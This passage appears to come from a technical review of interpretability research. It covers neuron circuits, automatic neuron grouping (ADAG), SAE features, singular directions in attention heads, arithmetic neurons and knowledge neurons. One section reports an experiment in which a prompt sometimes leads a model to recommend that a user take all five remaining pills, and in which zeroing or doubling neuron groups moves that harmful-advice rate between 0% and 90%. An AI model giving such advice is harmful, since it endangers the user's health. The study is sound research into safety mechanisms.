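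Circuits selected in this way reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges. Arora and colleagues describe this as 10% of the candidates, but it is 20% of the 500,000 they give as the maximum per example. A circuit with 100,000 edges among 1,000 neurons has about 100 edges per neuron. The evidence for small circuits therefore applies to nodes and not to the edges between them, as there are far too many edges for anyone to read.

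### From Dallas to Austin

Agreement takes little reasoning, so Arora and colleagues turned to a question that requires two steps: "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues had studied this question in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) with cross-layer transcoders, whose learned features stand in for the computation of MLP blocks. They found that the model first recalls Texas and then its capital. Arora and colleagues wanted to know whether they could find the same steps in the plain neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

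They wrote 50 questions of this type and traced the sum of the five highest logits. A node stayed in the circuit if it accounted for at least 0.5% of that sum. For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. They then read automatic descriptions of these neurons and picked out 23 whose descriptions were particularly meaningful. These 23 fell into the same six groups as the features of Lindsey and colleagues. In the table, L23/N8079− means the negative activations of neuron 8079 in layer 23.

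| Group | Neurons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | L4/N13489−, active in several languages |
| State | 6 | L19/N4478+, statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | L0/N12136−, mainly Houston |
| Texas | 2 | L21/N3093+ |
| Say a capital | 4 | L23/N8079−, "is" in statements about state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | L30/N8371+, words ending in "un" |

To test the groups, they multiplied the activations of all neurons in a group by a factor between −4 and 4, a procedure called steering. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For instance, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer.

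The steering results are good evidence that the five groups affect the answer in roughly the way their names suggest, but weaker evidence that neurons reveal the same algorithm as transcoders. The researchers knew the six categories beforehand and chose neurons with meaningful descriptions, which left 234 of the 257 neurons unexplained. They also selected one steering factor for each group, and a factor of −4 may produce activations that the model never reaches on its own. They report steering effects for the 23 chosen neurons, but no faithfulness score like those for agreement.

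They had already excluded 12 neurons by hand. These neurons appeared in every dataset's circuits at many token positions and seemed to carry no task-specific information. Leaving them out makes a circuit easier to read, but a neuron that is always active can still be necessary. Some of them may also have appeared in the circuits because of the choice of task score. A neuron that raises all five top logits equally gets a high score, even though it doesn't affect which of the five is largest.

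Arora and colleagues tested one neuron on all 50 questions in the dataset, which avoids relying on a hand-picked example. They multiplied the activation of L23/N8079−, which had the highest score in the "say a capital" group, by factors from 0 to 2. On most questions, this alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. So one neuron can have a large and consistent effect, at least on whether the model names a capital or a state. The experiment doesn't suggest that the neuron stores which city is the capital of Texas.

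On addition, single neurons matched the expected quantities even more closely. Arora and colleagues traced 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose scores separate sums ending in a given digit from all others. They measured the separation with the AUROC, the probability that a random sum with the right ending gets a higher score than a random sum without it. A value of 0.5 is chance, and values near 0 are as informative as values near 1. Every final digit had at least one neuron at 0.9 or above, or 0.1 or below, and the best neuron for sums ending in 1 reached 0.999. To check against chance findings, they ran the same search for remainders after division by 2 to 9. They found one neuron that separates odd from even sums, one for multiples of 5 and almost nothing else, as expected of a model that adds in base ten.

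The automatic descriptions generally missed these roles. For example, the description for the neuron at 0.999 concerns the word "and" before lists. The neuron circuit contained the right units, but a reader relying on the descriptions would not have recognised them.

For antonyms, tested on 54 prompts in nine languages, the search found hundreds of neurons that track the language of the prompt and tens that track the word in question or its scale, such as temperature. It found no neuron that encodes "opposite of" across all the prompts, whereas in the capitals task one neuron mattered on every prompt.

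Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They call for a principled way to group neurons and for better automatic descriptions.

### Grouping and describing neurons automatically

The same four researchers took up both tasks in a follow-up, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). ADAG is a program that traces a circuit with RelP, groups the circuit's neurons and uses language models to describe each group.

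Researchers usually describe neurons using the passages that activate them most and the output words they promote directly. Arora and colleagues argue that this is too local. They sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found that the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. Their method, ADAG, therefore gives each neuron two profiles for every prompt. The input profile records how much each earlier token contributes to the neuron's activation, and the output profile records how much the neuron adds to each of the top logits.

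ADAG groups neurons whose input and output profiles are both similar. It sets negative similarities to zero and takes the harmonic mean of the two values, which is low whenever either value is low. An input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.6 give 0.72. If the output similarity is instead −0.8, because one neuron promotes what the other suppresses, the result is 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.05. Separating opposing neurons matters for steering, because in one group they would partly cancel, as they do inside an MLP block.

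With ADAG's 64 groups on the capitals data, almost no pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output. With k-means, a standard clustering method, 10.3% of pairs did. However, ADAG's groups are not sharply separated. Their silhouette score is only 0.19, on a scale from −1 to 1 where higher scores mean more distinct groups. The researchers also set the number of groups by hand, at 64 for capitals and 20 for another task, so the pipeline they describe as fully automated still depends on a human choice of granularity.

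To evaluate the descriptions, they asked a language model to predict a group's profiles from its description alone and correlated the predictions with the real values. They compared ADAG with an expert annotator on eight groups that people had put together by hand:

| | Expert annotator | ADAG |
|---|---|---|
| Input descriptions | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Output descriptions | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The comparison is biased towards ADAG, which writes 20 candidate descriptions and keeps the one that scores highest on the same measure. For output descriptions, the model that makes the predictions also wrote the candidates, and it may predict better from its own phrasing than from a person's. Even so, the annotator's input description scored clearly higher for the "say Austin" group (0.665 against 0.437). Automatic descriptions still seem usable at a scale where no human could write them.

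ADAG did recover the main steps of the Dallas question without anyone choosing neurons. The model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Arora and colleagues set the activations of one group at a time to zero:

| Group set to zero | Most probable answers |
|---|---|
| "capital city first token" | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
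| "not[southern capitals]" | Austin 98.4%, Texas 1.2% |

These effects fit the labels, and multiplying by zero is a milder intervention than multiplying by −4. Most groups made little difference, and only three of the 25 listed for this question lowered the probability of "Austin" by more than three percentage points. Several of the others have labels about places such as Hawaii or Iowa.

Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to a prompt that sometimes leads the model to give dangerous medical advice. A user in a hurry complains about the model's "ridiculous" advice and says that five pills are left over, and the model may recommend taking all five. Chowdhury and colleagues had produced about 150 variants of this prompt, which elicited harmful advice at very different rates. ADAG sorted the neurons from the circuits for these variants into 20 groups. The original prompt produced harmful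 advice 28% of the time. Arora and colleagues intervened on this prompt by setting groups to zero or doubling them.

| Label of the group | Neurons | Harmful advice at zero | Harmful advice when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
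| unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups behave as hoped. The first responds to the word "pills" and makes harmful answers less likely, while the second responds to "ridiculous" and makes them more likely. Moving the rate this far with groups of only 13 and 23 neurons is a strong result, although 21% of the answers were incoherent when the first group was set to zero.

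The last two labels are misleading. Removing the "medication safety deflection" group should have made harmful advice more common, but it eliminated such advice. Removing the "unsafe pill advice framing" group doubled the rate of harmful advice. A group's label summarises what activates its neurons and which next tokens they promote, and neither determines what happens over a whole generated answer. Anyone using these labels to find a safety mechanism would still have to steer each group to learn what it does.

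### Plain coordinates, SAE features and learned directions

The agreement experiment compares neurons and SAE features by the size of the circuits they produce. A second part of the MIB benchmark tests which units best isolate a single concept. Mueller and colleagues start from a hypothesis about the intermediate values that a model computes, such as the carried 1 in an addition. They run the model on 17 + 25 and replace the part of the activation vector that they think holds the carry with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If they are right, the answer changes from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

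They compare several ways of choosing what to swap. One trains a mask that selects plain coordinates of the vector, and another trains the same kind of mask over SAE features. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new directions in the vector, using the hypothesis as its training signal. The simplest method swaps the whole vector. These are results for Llama 3.1, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

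| Concept | DAS | Plain coordinates | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right choice in a multiple-choice question | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| The answer itself | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Carried one in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

SAE features had a lower average than plain coordinates in all 16 comparisons across Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. This supports Arora and colleagues' doubts about whether SAEs improve on what the model already provides. However, both studies use the Llama Scope SAEs for Llama 3.1, so a weakness in those SAEs would affect both.

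The result is not direct evidence for MLP neurons. Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" for a coordinate of any hidden vector, and the vectors in these tests come from the residual stream, where the architecture gives the coordinate axes no special role. A mask can also select many coordinates at once, so it may succeed even if no single coordinate has a recognisable meaning.

DAS had the highest average in most comparisons, which is evidence against both neurons and SAE features as the natural units of a concept. Mueller and colleagues conclude that directions not aligned with the coordinate axes are generally better units. But DAS was slightly behind plain coordinates on the carried one in Gemma 2, where all methods were at about chance. In Llama 3.1, every method isolated the multiple-choice answer almost perfectly in the best layers.

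DAS also has the advantage over circuit tracing that it learns its directions from a stated hypothesis about the concept, though RelP can find neurons that no one has thought to look for. Learned directions may also help more in the residual stream, whose axes are largely arbitrary, than in the hidden layer of an MLP block. Comparing DAS with a mask over neurons, both trained on that hidden layer, would test more directly whether single neurons are the right unit.

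## Inside an attention head: channels or directions

Dividing a head makes sense only if it does more than one job. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, surveyed all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with SAEs. Each SAE reads the channels of all twelve heads in a layer, so a feature's direction has twelve slices, one per head. The length of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the feature. For each head, they examined the ten features with the largest share in it. They judged these features to be closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of heads do at least two different tasks.

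This estimate depends on human judgement of a small sample, and a head's features may share a theme too abstract to notice in ten of them. Kissane and colleagues therefore checked one head without SAEs. Head 10.2 seemed to both copy digits from earlier in a text and complete web addresses. They built a dataset for each task, ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time, and found that ablating 10.2 had the largest effect on both tasks. The head takes part in two unrelated tasks, but ablating the whole head cannot show whether they use separate parts of it.

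### Dividing a head into singular directions

Unlike attention channels, the products of a head's matrices don't depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through Ω = W_Qᵀ W_K, and the head's output depends on the other two matrices only through W_O W_V. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes either product as a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σₖ σₖ *u*ₖ *v*ₖᵀ

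The vectors *u*ₖ have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another, and so do the vectors *v*ₖ. The singular value σₖ gives the strength of piece *k*. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 channels, so at most 64 pieces have a nonzero singular value. These pieces are the head's singular directions.

In W_O W_V, direction *k* measures how much of *v*ₖ an attended token contains and writes a proportional amount of *u*ₖ. In Ω, it tests a pair of tokens. With *r* for the stream at the attending position and *s* for the stream at an earlier one, the attention score (up to a constant factor) is

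*r*ᵀ Ω *s* = Σₖ σₖ (*u*ₖ · *r*)(*v*ₖ · *s*)

so direction *k* adds a lot only if *r* contains *u*ₖ and *s* contains *v*ₖ.

Consider an invented head with two channels and a stream of two coordinates, where

W_O W_V = [6 8; 4 −3]

The singular values are 10 and 5. The first direction reads (0.6, 0.8) and writes (1, 0), while the second reads (0.8, −0.6) and writes (0, 1). Suppose that digits have the stream vector (0.6, 0.8) and pieces of web addresses have (0.8, −0.6). The first output coordinate makes the digit more likely to appear again, and the second promotes the rest of the address. If the value matrix is the identity, the two channels equal the two stream coordinates, and removing parts of the head has these effects:

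| | Output for a digit | Output for a web address |
|---|---|---|
| Whole head | (10, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Channel 1 ablated | (6.4, −2.4) | (−4.8, 1.8) |
| Direction 1 removed | (0, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Direction 2 removed | (10, 0) | (0, 0) |

Ablating a channel damages both jobs, but removing a singular direction stops one and leaves the other intact.

The split is clean only because the vectors for the two kinds of token are at right angles, as singular directions must be. If web addresses had the stream vector (1, 0) instead, the head would need the matrix [0 12.5; 5 −3.75] to produce the same outputs. Removing the first singular direction of that matrix changes the output for a digit from (10, 0) to about (1.1, 3.1), so the head mainly promotes web addresses after a digit. Singular directions therefore separate a head's jobs only if the model represents the relevant features at right angles.

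### Learning which directions a task needs

*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) decomposes every head and MLP block of GPT-2 small in this way. To include the biases, it prepends a constant 1 to each stream vector and enlarges the matrices to match. The augmented query-key matrix still has 64 nonzero singular values, and the augmented value-output matrix has 65. The two matrices of each MLP block are decomposed separately. Decomposing MLP blocks is harder to justify than decomposing heads, because the directions mix neurons that the nonlinearity acts on one at a time.

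Each direction gets a mask between 0 and 1. In the value-output and MLP matrices, the mask mixes ordinary and twin activations, as in Haider and colleagues' node pruning. In the query-key matrix, the mask only shrinks the direction's contribution, because mixing in the twin would combine two sets of scores in one softmax. Training minimises the KL divergence from the full model plus a penalty on the sum of the masks.

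| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Exact match | Accuracy (full model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7% | 0.21 | 77% | 70% (79%) |
| Greater-than | 4.8% | 0.23 | 33% | not given |
| Gendered pronouns | 3.2% | 0.13 | 86% | 75% (77%) |

The percentages correspond to about 3,200, 1,800 and 1,200 of the model's 37,020 directions with nonzero singular values. Ahmad and colleagues also report removing 98.7% of directions on IOI, but this figure includes about 200,000 directions that had no effect to begin with because their singular values are zero. They count a direction as kept if its mask exceeds 0.01, so some kept directions may operate well below full strength.

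A small share of directions preserves most of the pronoun behaviour and somewhat less of IOI. The greater-than result is hard to judge because exact match appears to be the share of prompts on which the masked and full models have the same top prediction, and two different years can both be right. The usual greater-than score would show whether the masked model still compares years. On all three tasks, the learned selection of directions had a much lower divergence than the largest singular directions or random ones. Training the same masks on attention channels would test more directly whether singular directions are the better unit.

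Ahmad and colleagues then examined head 9.6, one of the name movers in the IOI circuit. They assign functions to three of its query-key directions:

| Direction | Mask | Reported function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | detects the start of the text | very high scores for the first token only |
| 7 | 0.64 | separates names from actions | names average +3.52, verbs −4.44 |
| 28 | 0.97 | picks out names | "Kevin" scores 5.22 at first mention, 2.07 at second |

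The label for direction 28 is only roughly accurate, since the word "and" scores between 2.92 and 3.85, higher than the second "Kevin". The three directions all add to one attention score before the softmax, though Ahmad and colleagues describe their functions as independent computations. Attending to names and ignoring verbs are both part of a name mover's known function, whereas the two tasks of head 10.2 are unrelated. None of the three functions, as described, separates "Mary" from the first "John", the choice that determines the answer. In head 10.0, another name mover, Ahmad and colleagues found a direction that favours the right name, but only in 54% to 59% of cases.

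A direction can also seem useful without being necessary. In 91% of greater-than prompts, direction 26 of head 9.1 gives its highest score to the two digits of the year that matter for the task, yet its mask is almost zero. Direction 59 does so in 82% of prompts and has a mask of 1. Several directions of this head select the same token, so some of them may be unnecessary for the task.

One value-output direction of head 10.9 always raises or lowers words such as "she" and "her" together, by an amount that depends on the prompt. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the activations of such directions with their averages from prompts of the other gender, which flipped 83.5% of the model's "he" predictions but only 4.7% of its "she" predictions. Doubling the singular values raised these rates to 100% and 67%, and flipping every prediction of both kinds required multiplying the values by five. The directions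 therefore have a causal effect on the pronoun, but at their natural strength they account for only part of the preference for "she".

### When singular directions should match features

These results don't explain why a head's singular directions should match anything meaningful. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) looked for an explanation in the query-key matrix, using a toy model whose features they could observe directly. In this model, each token is a sum of feature vectors. A head learns to attend when one chosen feature is in the attending token and another is in the attended token. Training also penalises the model when it cannot recover which features a token contains.

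With 20 features in ten dimensions and one chosen pair, the trained matrix had a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors matched the pair. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 chosen pairs, all 20 pairs matched. Franco and colleagues also prove a result for one pair when the features are fixed. Let the columns of X be the features that can occur in attending tokens and the columns of Y those in attended tokens, with *x*₁ and *y*₁ the chosen pair. The trained matrix then has one nonzero singular value, with singular vectors

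*u*₁ ∝ (XXᵀ)⁻¹ *x*₁

*v*₁ ∝ (YYᵀ)⁻¹ *y*₁

The inverse matrices tilt each vector away from directions where many other features lie. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, XXᵀ and YYᵀ are multiples of the identity and the match is exact. The proof assumes that the target attention pattern comes from a matrix of this form and shows that training recovers it. The proof's relevance to real heads depends on whether their task resembles that target.

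Matching several features at once also requires the features to be at right angles to each other. In the toy model they become so during training, because overlapping features are harder to recover. Features in a language model are more constrained, because the 144 heads of GPT-2 small share one residual stream and an arrangement that suits one head may not suit the others. Franco and colleagues study a single head and do not settle whether one arrangement can suit them all.

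Real features are also far from evenly spread. A second theorem guarantees an approximate match if a measure of unevenness is well below 1/2, but for GPT-2's SAE features the measure is between 10 and 55, depending on the layer, so the guarantee doesn't apply. When Franco and colleagues gave the toy model fixed features with similar unevenness, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. A cosine of 0.75 corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees, so the features and singular vectors are clearly related but don't match closely.

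Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of the hypothesis. If a head attends to a token because of a few features, and each feature matches a singular direction, then a few terms of the sum over directions should account for most of the score. They decomposed the difference between the attended token's score and the average score of the other tokens, because softmax depends only on differences between scores.

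In the IOI heads of Pythia-160M, a small language model released with checkpoints from its training, the sum became more concentrated during training. By the end, one to four directions were typically enough to reach the full score difference. Many heads in GPT-2 also needed only a few directions. A few dominant singular values cannot explain this concentration. The largest terms often came from directions with small singular values, and the concentration disappeared when Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values.

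The count of one to four may make the sums look simpler than they are, because it is the smallest number of terms whose total reaches the score difference. If the difference is 2 and the terms are 5 and −3, only one direction is counted. A separate measure based on absolute values, which avoids this cancellation, also showed growing concentration. But the rotation creates a different head, so it can't be used to compare two ways of dividing the same head. Rotating only the channels inside the original head would allow that comparison.

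Some heads may have no short description of this kind. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) points out that heads which detect identical tokens do not test for a few particular directions. The simplest comparison of two tokens is the dot product of their vectors, which makes Ω the identity matrix. Its singular values are all equal, so any set of perpendicular directions is a valid decomposition. The duplicate-token heads of the IOI circuit may be close to this case.

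### Features spread over several heads

Dividing a head doesn't help if the unit of interest extends beyond it. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, measured how often this happens in Pythia-160M. For each layer, they trained a replacement with about 6,000 small heads in place of the original twelve. Each small head writes along a single direction, and only 64 are active at any token. For each small head, they then calculated how much each original head contributes and counted how many original heads account for more than 90% of the total.

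| Original heads needed | Share of small heads |
|---|---|
| One | about 1/2 |
| Two | about 1/4 |
| Three | about 1/8 |
| More than three | about 1/8 |

By this count, about half of the units extend over several heads. In their main text, He and colleagues give the share as only about 25%, which would fit a count of units that need three or more heads. The 90% threshold is strict, because a unit that gets 85% of its output from one head still counts as spread over several. The units also come from a trained replacement that reproduces the attention layers imperfectly, so the original model may divide its work differently.

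One example is a unit that predicts "you" when the current text repeats an earlier passage containing that word. Heads 5.0 and 5.7, both known to continue repeated text, contribute almost equally to this unit. If each head adds 1.0 to the logit of "you", a search that discards contributions below 1.5 will miss both. Splitting either head into singular directions makes this worse, since no direction can contain more than its own head's half of the unit.

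He and colleagues also found that the replacement became much less accurate when its small heads had fewer than 64 query-key dimensions, the number in the original heads. They suggest that even a single unit needs many dimensions to decide where to attend. This could be consistent with the one to four directions that Franco and colleagues found, because they counted directions for one pair of tokens at a time. A head could use a few directions on each prompt and most of its 64 dimensions over a large body of text.

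Kissane and colleagues trained their SAEs on whole layers so that a feature could extend over several heads. On IOI, Wang and colleagues had analyzed whole heads and found that the S-inhibition heads pass on the position of the repeated name, but they did not know how the model encodes it. The SAEs helped explain this encoding. In layer 5, Kissane and colleagues found three SAE features that respond to a repeated name according to whether it first appeared before or after "and".

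They tested this idea without the SAEs by patching the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John". One variant of the prompt changed the names and added filler text but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". Patching in its outputs preserved 93% of the logit difference, measured against zero ablation of those outputs. When the only change was from "and" to "alongside", patching preserved 43%. Because they patched the combined output of all the heads in each layer, the result holds however the signal is divided among them.

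## What it takes for a neuron to be responsible for a behaviour

The architecture fixes the axes of an MLP block's hidden layer, so it makes sense to ask whether a particular neuron is responsible for a behaviour. Researchers mean at least four things by "responsible", and evidence for one is often only weak evidence for the others. Each claim has its own test, which works for a set of neurons as well as for a single one.

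| | Claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | The neuron is active during the behaviour | Compare its activation on prompts that call for the behaviour and on similar prompts that do not |
| Necessity | The behaviour fails without it | Ablate the neuron and check whether the model still gives the right answer |
| Influence | Changing it alone changes the behaviour | Give the neuron another value, leave the other neurons alone, and check for a predicted change in the answer |
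| Specificity | It affects little else | Repeat the ablation or the change on other tasks |

A neuron can be highly active when a model processes a fact without being necessary for the model to recall it. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) picked out about four highly active neurons for each of thousands of facts in BERT, a language model that fills in blanks. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by only 1.5% on average. Their mean activation was 2.47 on sentences that express the fact and 2.24 on random text, so they were active almost regardless of the topic.

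A neuron can also have influence without being necessary. Ablating one of two redundant neurons changes nothing, but switching on either one in a twin prompt where both are inactive can produce the whole behaviour. The reverse happens when later layers respond only if both neurons are active. Ablating either one then destroys the behaviour, while switching on just one in the twin prompt does nothing.

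A neuron can pass both tests and still lack specificity. Suppose a neuron makes all numbers more likely as the next token. Without it, a model might fail at addition, but would probably also do worse on dates and prices. Arora and colleagues found a state-capital neuron that does influence the model's answers, since rescaling it could switch the answer on most of their questions, but they did not test its effect on unrelated text in that experiment.

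### The neurons of the greater-than circuit

Hanna and colleagues first traced the greater-than task in GPT-2 small to whole components. A few attention heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLP blocks in layers 8 to 11 use it to make later years more likely. When the rest of the model received the "1701" prompt, this circuit scored 72.7%, nine points below the full model.

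They then looked inside the block in layer 10, which affects the logits mostly through its direct path. Patching that path lowered performance by 56%, while patching the path through the next block lowered it by 16%. They also patched the direct path of each of the layer 10 block's 3,072 neurons separately and ranked the neurons by how much the task score changed. For most neurons, the score barely changed.

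No single neuron can compute greater-than, because its activation only scales a fixed vector, while the first correct year depends on the start year. Summing the outputs of several neurons can solve this. For example, hypothetical neuron A adds 1 to the logit of every year after 40, and hypothetical neuron B adds 1 to the logit of every year after 80.

| Start year | Activation of A | Activation of B | Added to "20" | Added to "50" | Added to "90" |
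|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 70 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Together, the two neurons move the cut-off as the start year changes. Neuron A alone would always treat "50" and "90" alike.

The real neurons have less tidy roles. The third most important one contributes nothing for start years between about 10 and 50. The fourth favours later years whatever the start year, and the tenth makes all years less likely when the start year is near the end of the century. Together, the top ten produce a rough version of greater-than, and the top 100 or 200 (3% to 7% of the block) give a sharper cut-off.

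These numbers do not measure how many neurons the task requires, because Hanna and colleagues looked at the shape of the neurons' combined effect on the logits, not at the task score when only those neurons are left intact. Their ranking also leaves out any effect a neuron has through the next block. When they patched the top ten neurons together, the effect matched the sum of the ten separate effects. We would expect this on the direct path, where only layer normalisation stands between the neurons and the logits, so it does not rule out redundancy elsewhere.

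Tests on other prompts cast doubt on whether the component circuit is specific to its original task. It recovers 88.9% of performance when the sentence is about a price range instead of a span of years. But GPT-2 also uses it on sentences such as "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where the second year should be earlier, and wrongly predicts later years. The same circuit also makes the model tend to continue a short random sequence of years with a larger number. The blocks may therefore implement a general tendency to predict larger numbers, which happens to give the right answer on the original task. Because these tests used whole components, the neurons that matter inside block 10 could still differ between kinds of prompt.

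### Arithmetic neurons

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) analysed first components and then neurons in a larger model, Llama 3 8B. For each of the four operators, they used 100 prompts such as "226 − 68 =" to find the circuit and another 100 to test it. They patched one component at a time, replacing its activation with the one it had on a different arithmetic prompt. A component ranked highly if this made the original answer less likely and the other prompt's answer more likely.

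A few attention heads bring the two numbers and the operator to the last token, where MLP blocks produce the answer. Nikankin and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read the answer from the residual stream and found that this worked from layer 16 onwards. They therefore patched each neuron in the later MLP blocks separately and ranked them by their average effect.

The top 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, about 1.4% of each layer, were enough for high faithfulness. The test replaced the activations of the other neurons in these layers with their averages over arithmetic prompts, which still carry the information that a number should come next. The 3,200 neurons are therefore sufficient for choosing the right number when the model is already set to produce a number.

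Nikankin and colleagues write that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operator are unique to it, but their overlap figures suggest more sharing. When the sets for any two operators are combined, an average of 54% of the neurons belong to both. With 3,200 neurons per set, about 2,240 neurons, or 70% of each set, are shared. At most about 30% can therefore be unique to one operator, and many of these neurons serve arithmetic in general. The 45% seems to come from subtracting 54% from 100%, which gives the unshared portion of the combined set rather than of each operator's own set.

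They then asked what each neuron does. Many seem to follow a simple rule, or heuristic. Neuron 12439 in layer 24, for example, is highly active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and makes numbers in that range more likely. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one rule. For a rule that *k* prompts satisfy, the procedure takes the *k* prompts on which the neuron scores highest. The neuron matches the rule if at least 60% of those prompts satisfy it.

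This test is demanding for a narrow rule but weak for a broad one. For example, half of all prompts have an even first number, so a neuron that ignores whether the number is even would already reach about 50%. The list of possible rules is also long, with 83 remainder rules for each number in the sum. The 91% is therefore weaker evidence than the ablations.

In one ablation experiment, Nikankin and colleagues zeroed all the neurons matched to a rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on prompts that satisfy the rule, and generally by less on other arithmetic prompts. The neurons therefore contribute to answers on prompts their rules cover, but the model can usually answer correctly without any one group because several rules apply to each prompt.

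A second experiment removed neurons associated with all the rules that apply to a given prompt. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. Both sets came from the neurons that matter most for arithmetic, which makes this a stronger control than removing random neurons from the whole model, most of which do little on any arithmetic prompt. In training checkpoints of another model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied brought accuracy close to zero.

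The ablations support necessity and limited specificity, since different neurons matter for different sums. But both experiments used only arithmetic prompts, so they do not show whether the same neurons also matter for dates, ages or ordinary text.

The number of relevant neurons does not predict success either. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong, and the prompts it got wrong matched more heuristic neurons on average. For those prompts, the neurons' total contribution to the right answer was not strong enough, although the difference was small.

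### Do knowledge neurons store facts?

Facts are a harder case, because researchers have claimed that a few neurons store them. Dai and colleagues studied 27,738 facts in BERT, using several differently worded prompts for each, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They used integrated gradients, starting from zero activation, to score each neuron's effect on the probability of the right answer. They kept neurons that scored at least 20% of the maximum on most of a fact's prompts, because a neuron that responds to only one wording is unlikely to express the fact.

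"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" reports an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact in BERT. This number is partly a product of the method, which adjusted the share of a fact's prompts in which a neuron had to be identified until the average for each relation lay between two and five, so it cannot be evidence that BERT uses only four neurons for a fact.

The interventions are better evidence. Dai and colleagues compared these neurons with the highly active ones described earlier:

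| | Knowledge neurons | Highly active neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the right answer's probability at zero | −29% | −1.5% |
| Change when doubled | +31% | −1.3% |
| Mean activation on text about the whole fact | 0.49 | 2.47 |
| Mean activation on random text | −0.02 | 2.24 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |

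Knowledge neurons respond to the relevant topic, affect the probability of the correct answer and rarely overlap between unrelated facts. However, two facts about capitals share more than one neuron on average, so some of these neurons may represent the relation rather than the particular fact. The changes in probability are also relative. A fall of 29% could take the correct answer from 60% to 43%, and it might still be the model's first choice.

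In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same search on grammar, using sentence pairs that differ in whether a word such as "that" or "those" agrees with the following noun. In BERT, the search found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". It found the plural neuron, number 1094 in layer 9, for every pair of a plural determiner and a noun. Setting this neuron to zero also made other plural words less likely, including "two" and "several", which the search had not used.

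These results show that the search method is not specific to facts, but it may still work on facts, since a model could process both grammar and facts with a few neurons. A more serious problem is that changing the neurons often leaves the model's answer the same. When Niu and colleagues suppressed the number neurons, the share of sentences where BERT preferred the right word fell by at most 5.2 percentage points, from 100% to 94.8%. For facts, they cite measurements by Yao and colleagues, in which editing knowledge neurons successfully changed the model's answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

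Suppressing the plural neuron lowered the probability of "scattered", which can describe a singular noun but more often appears with plurals, so this neuron is not purely grammatical either. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons store patterns of which words occur together, and that these patterns do not amount to knowledge.

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Both find that a handful of neurons can shift the probability of an answer, and Niu and colleagues accept that information is concentrated in these neurons. Their results are evidence against the further claim that the neurons store a fact, since removing them should then usually remove the answer. But the edits that Yao and colleagues tested had to replace one answer with another, which is harder than weakening the original, so a neuron can contribute to recalling a fact even if editing it doesn't replace the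 answer.

### Hallucination neurons

A similar dispute has arisen over hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that predict hallucinations in six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families. They asked each model every question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron, they divided the length of the vector it adds to the block's output by the length of the whole output. They then trained a classifier to detect wrong answers from these ratios, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. They called the neurons with positive weights H-neurons.

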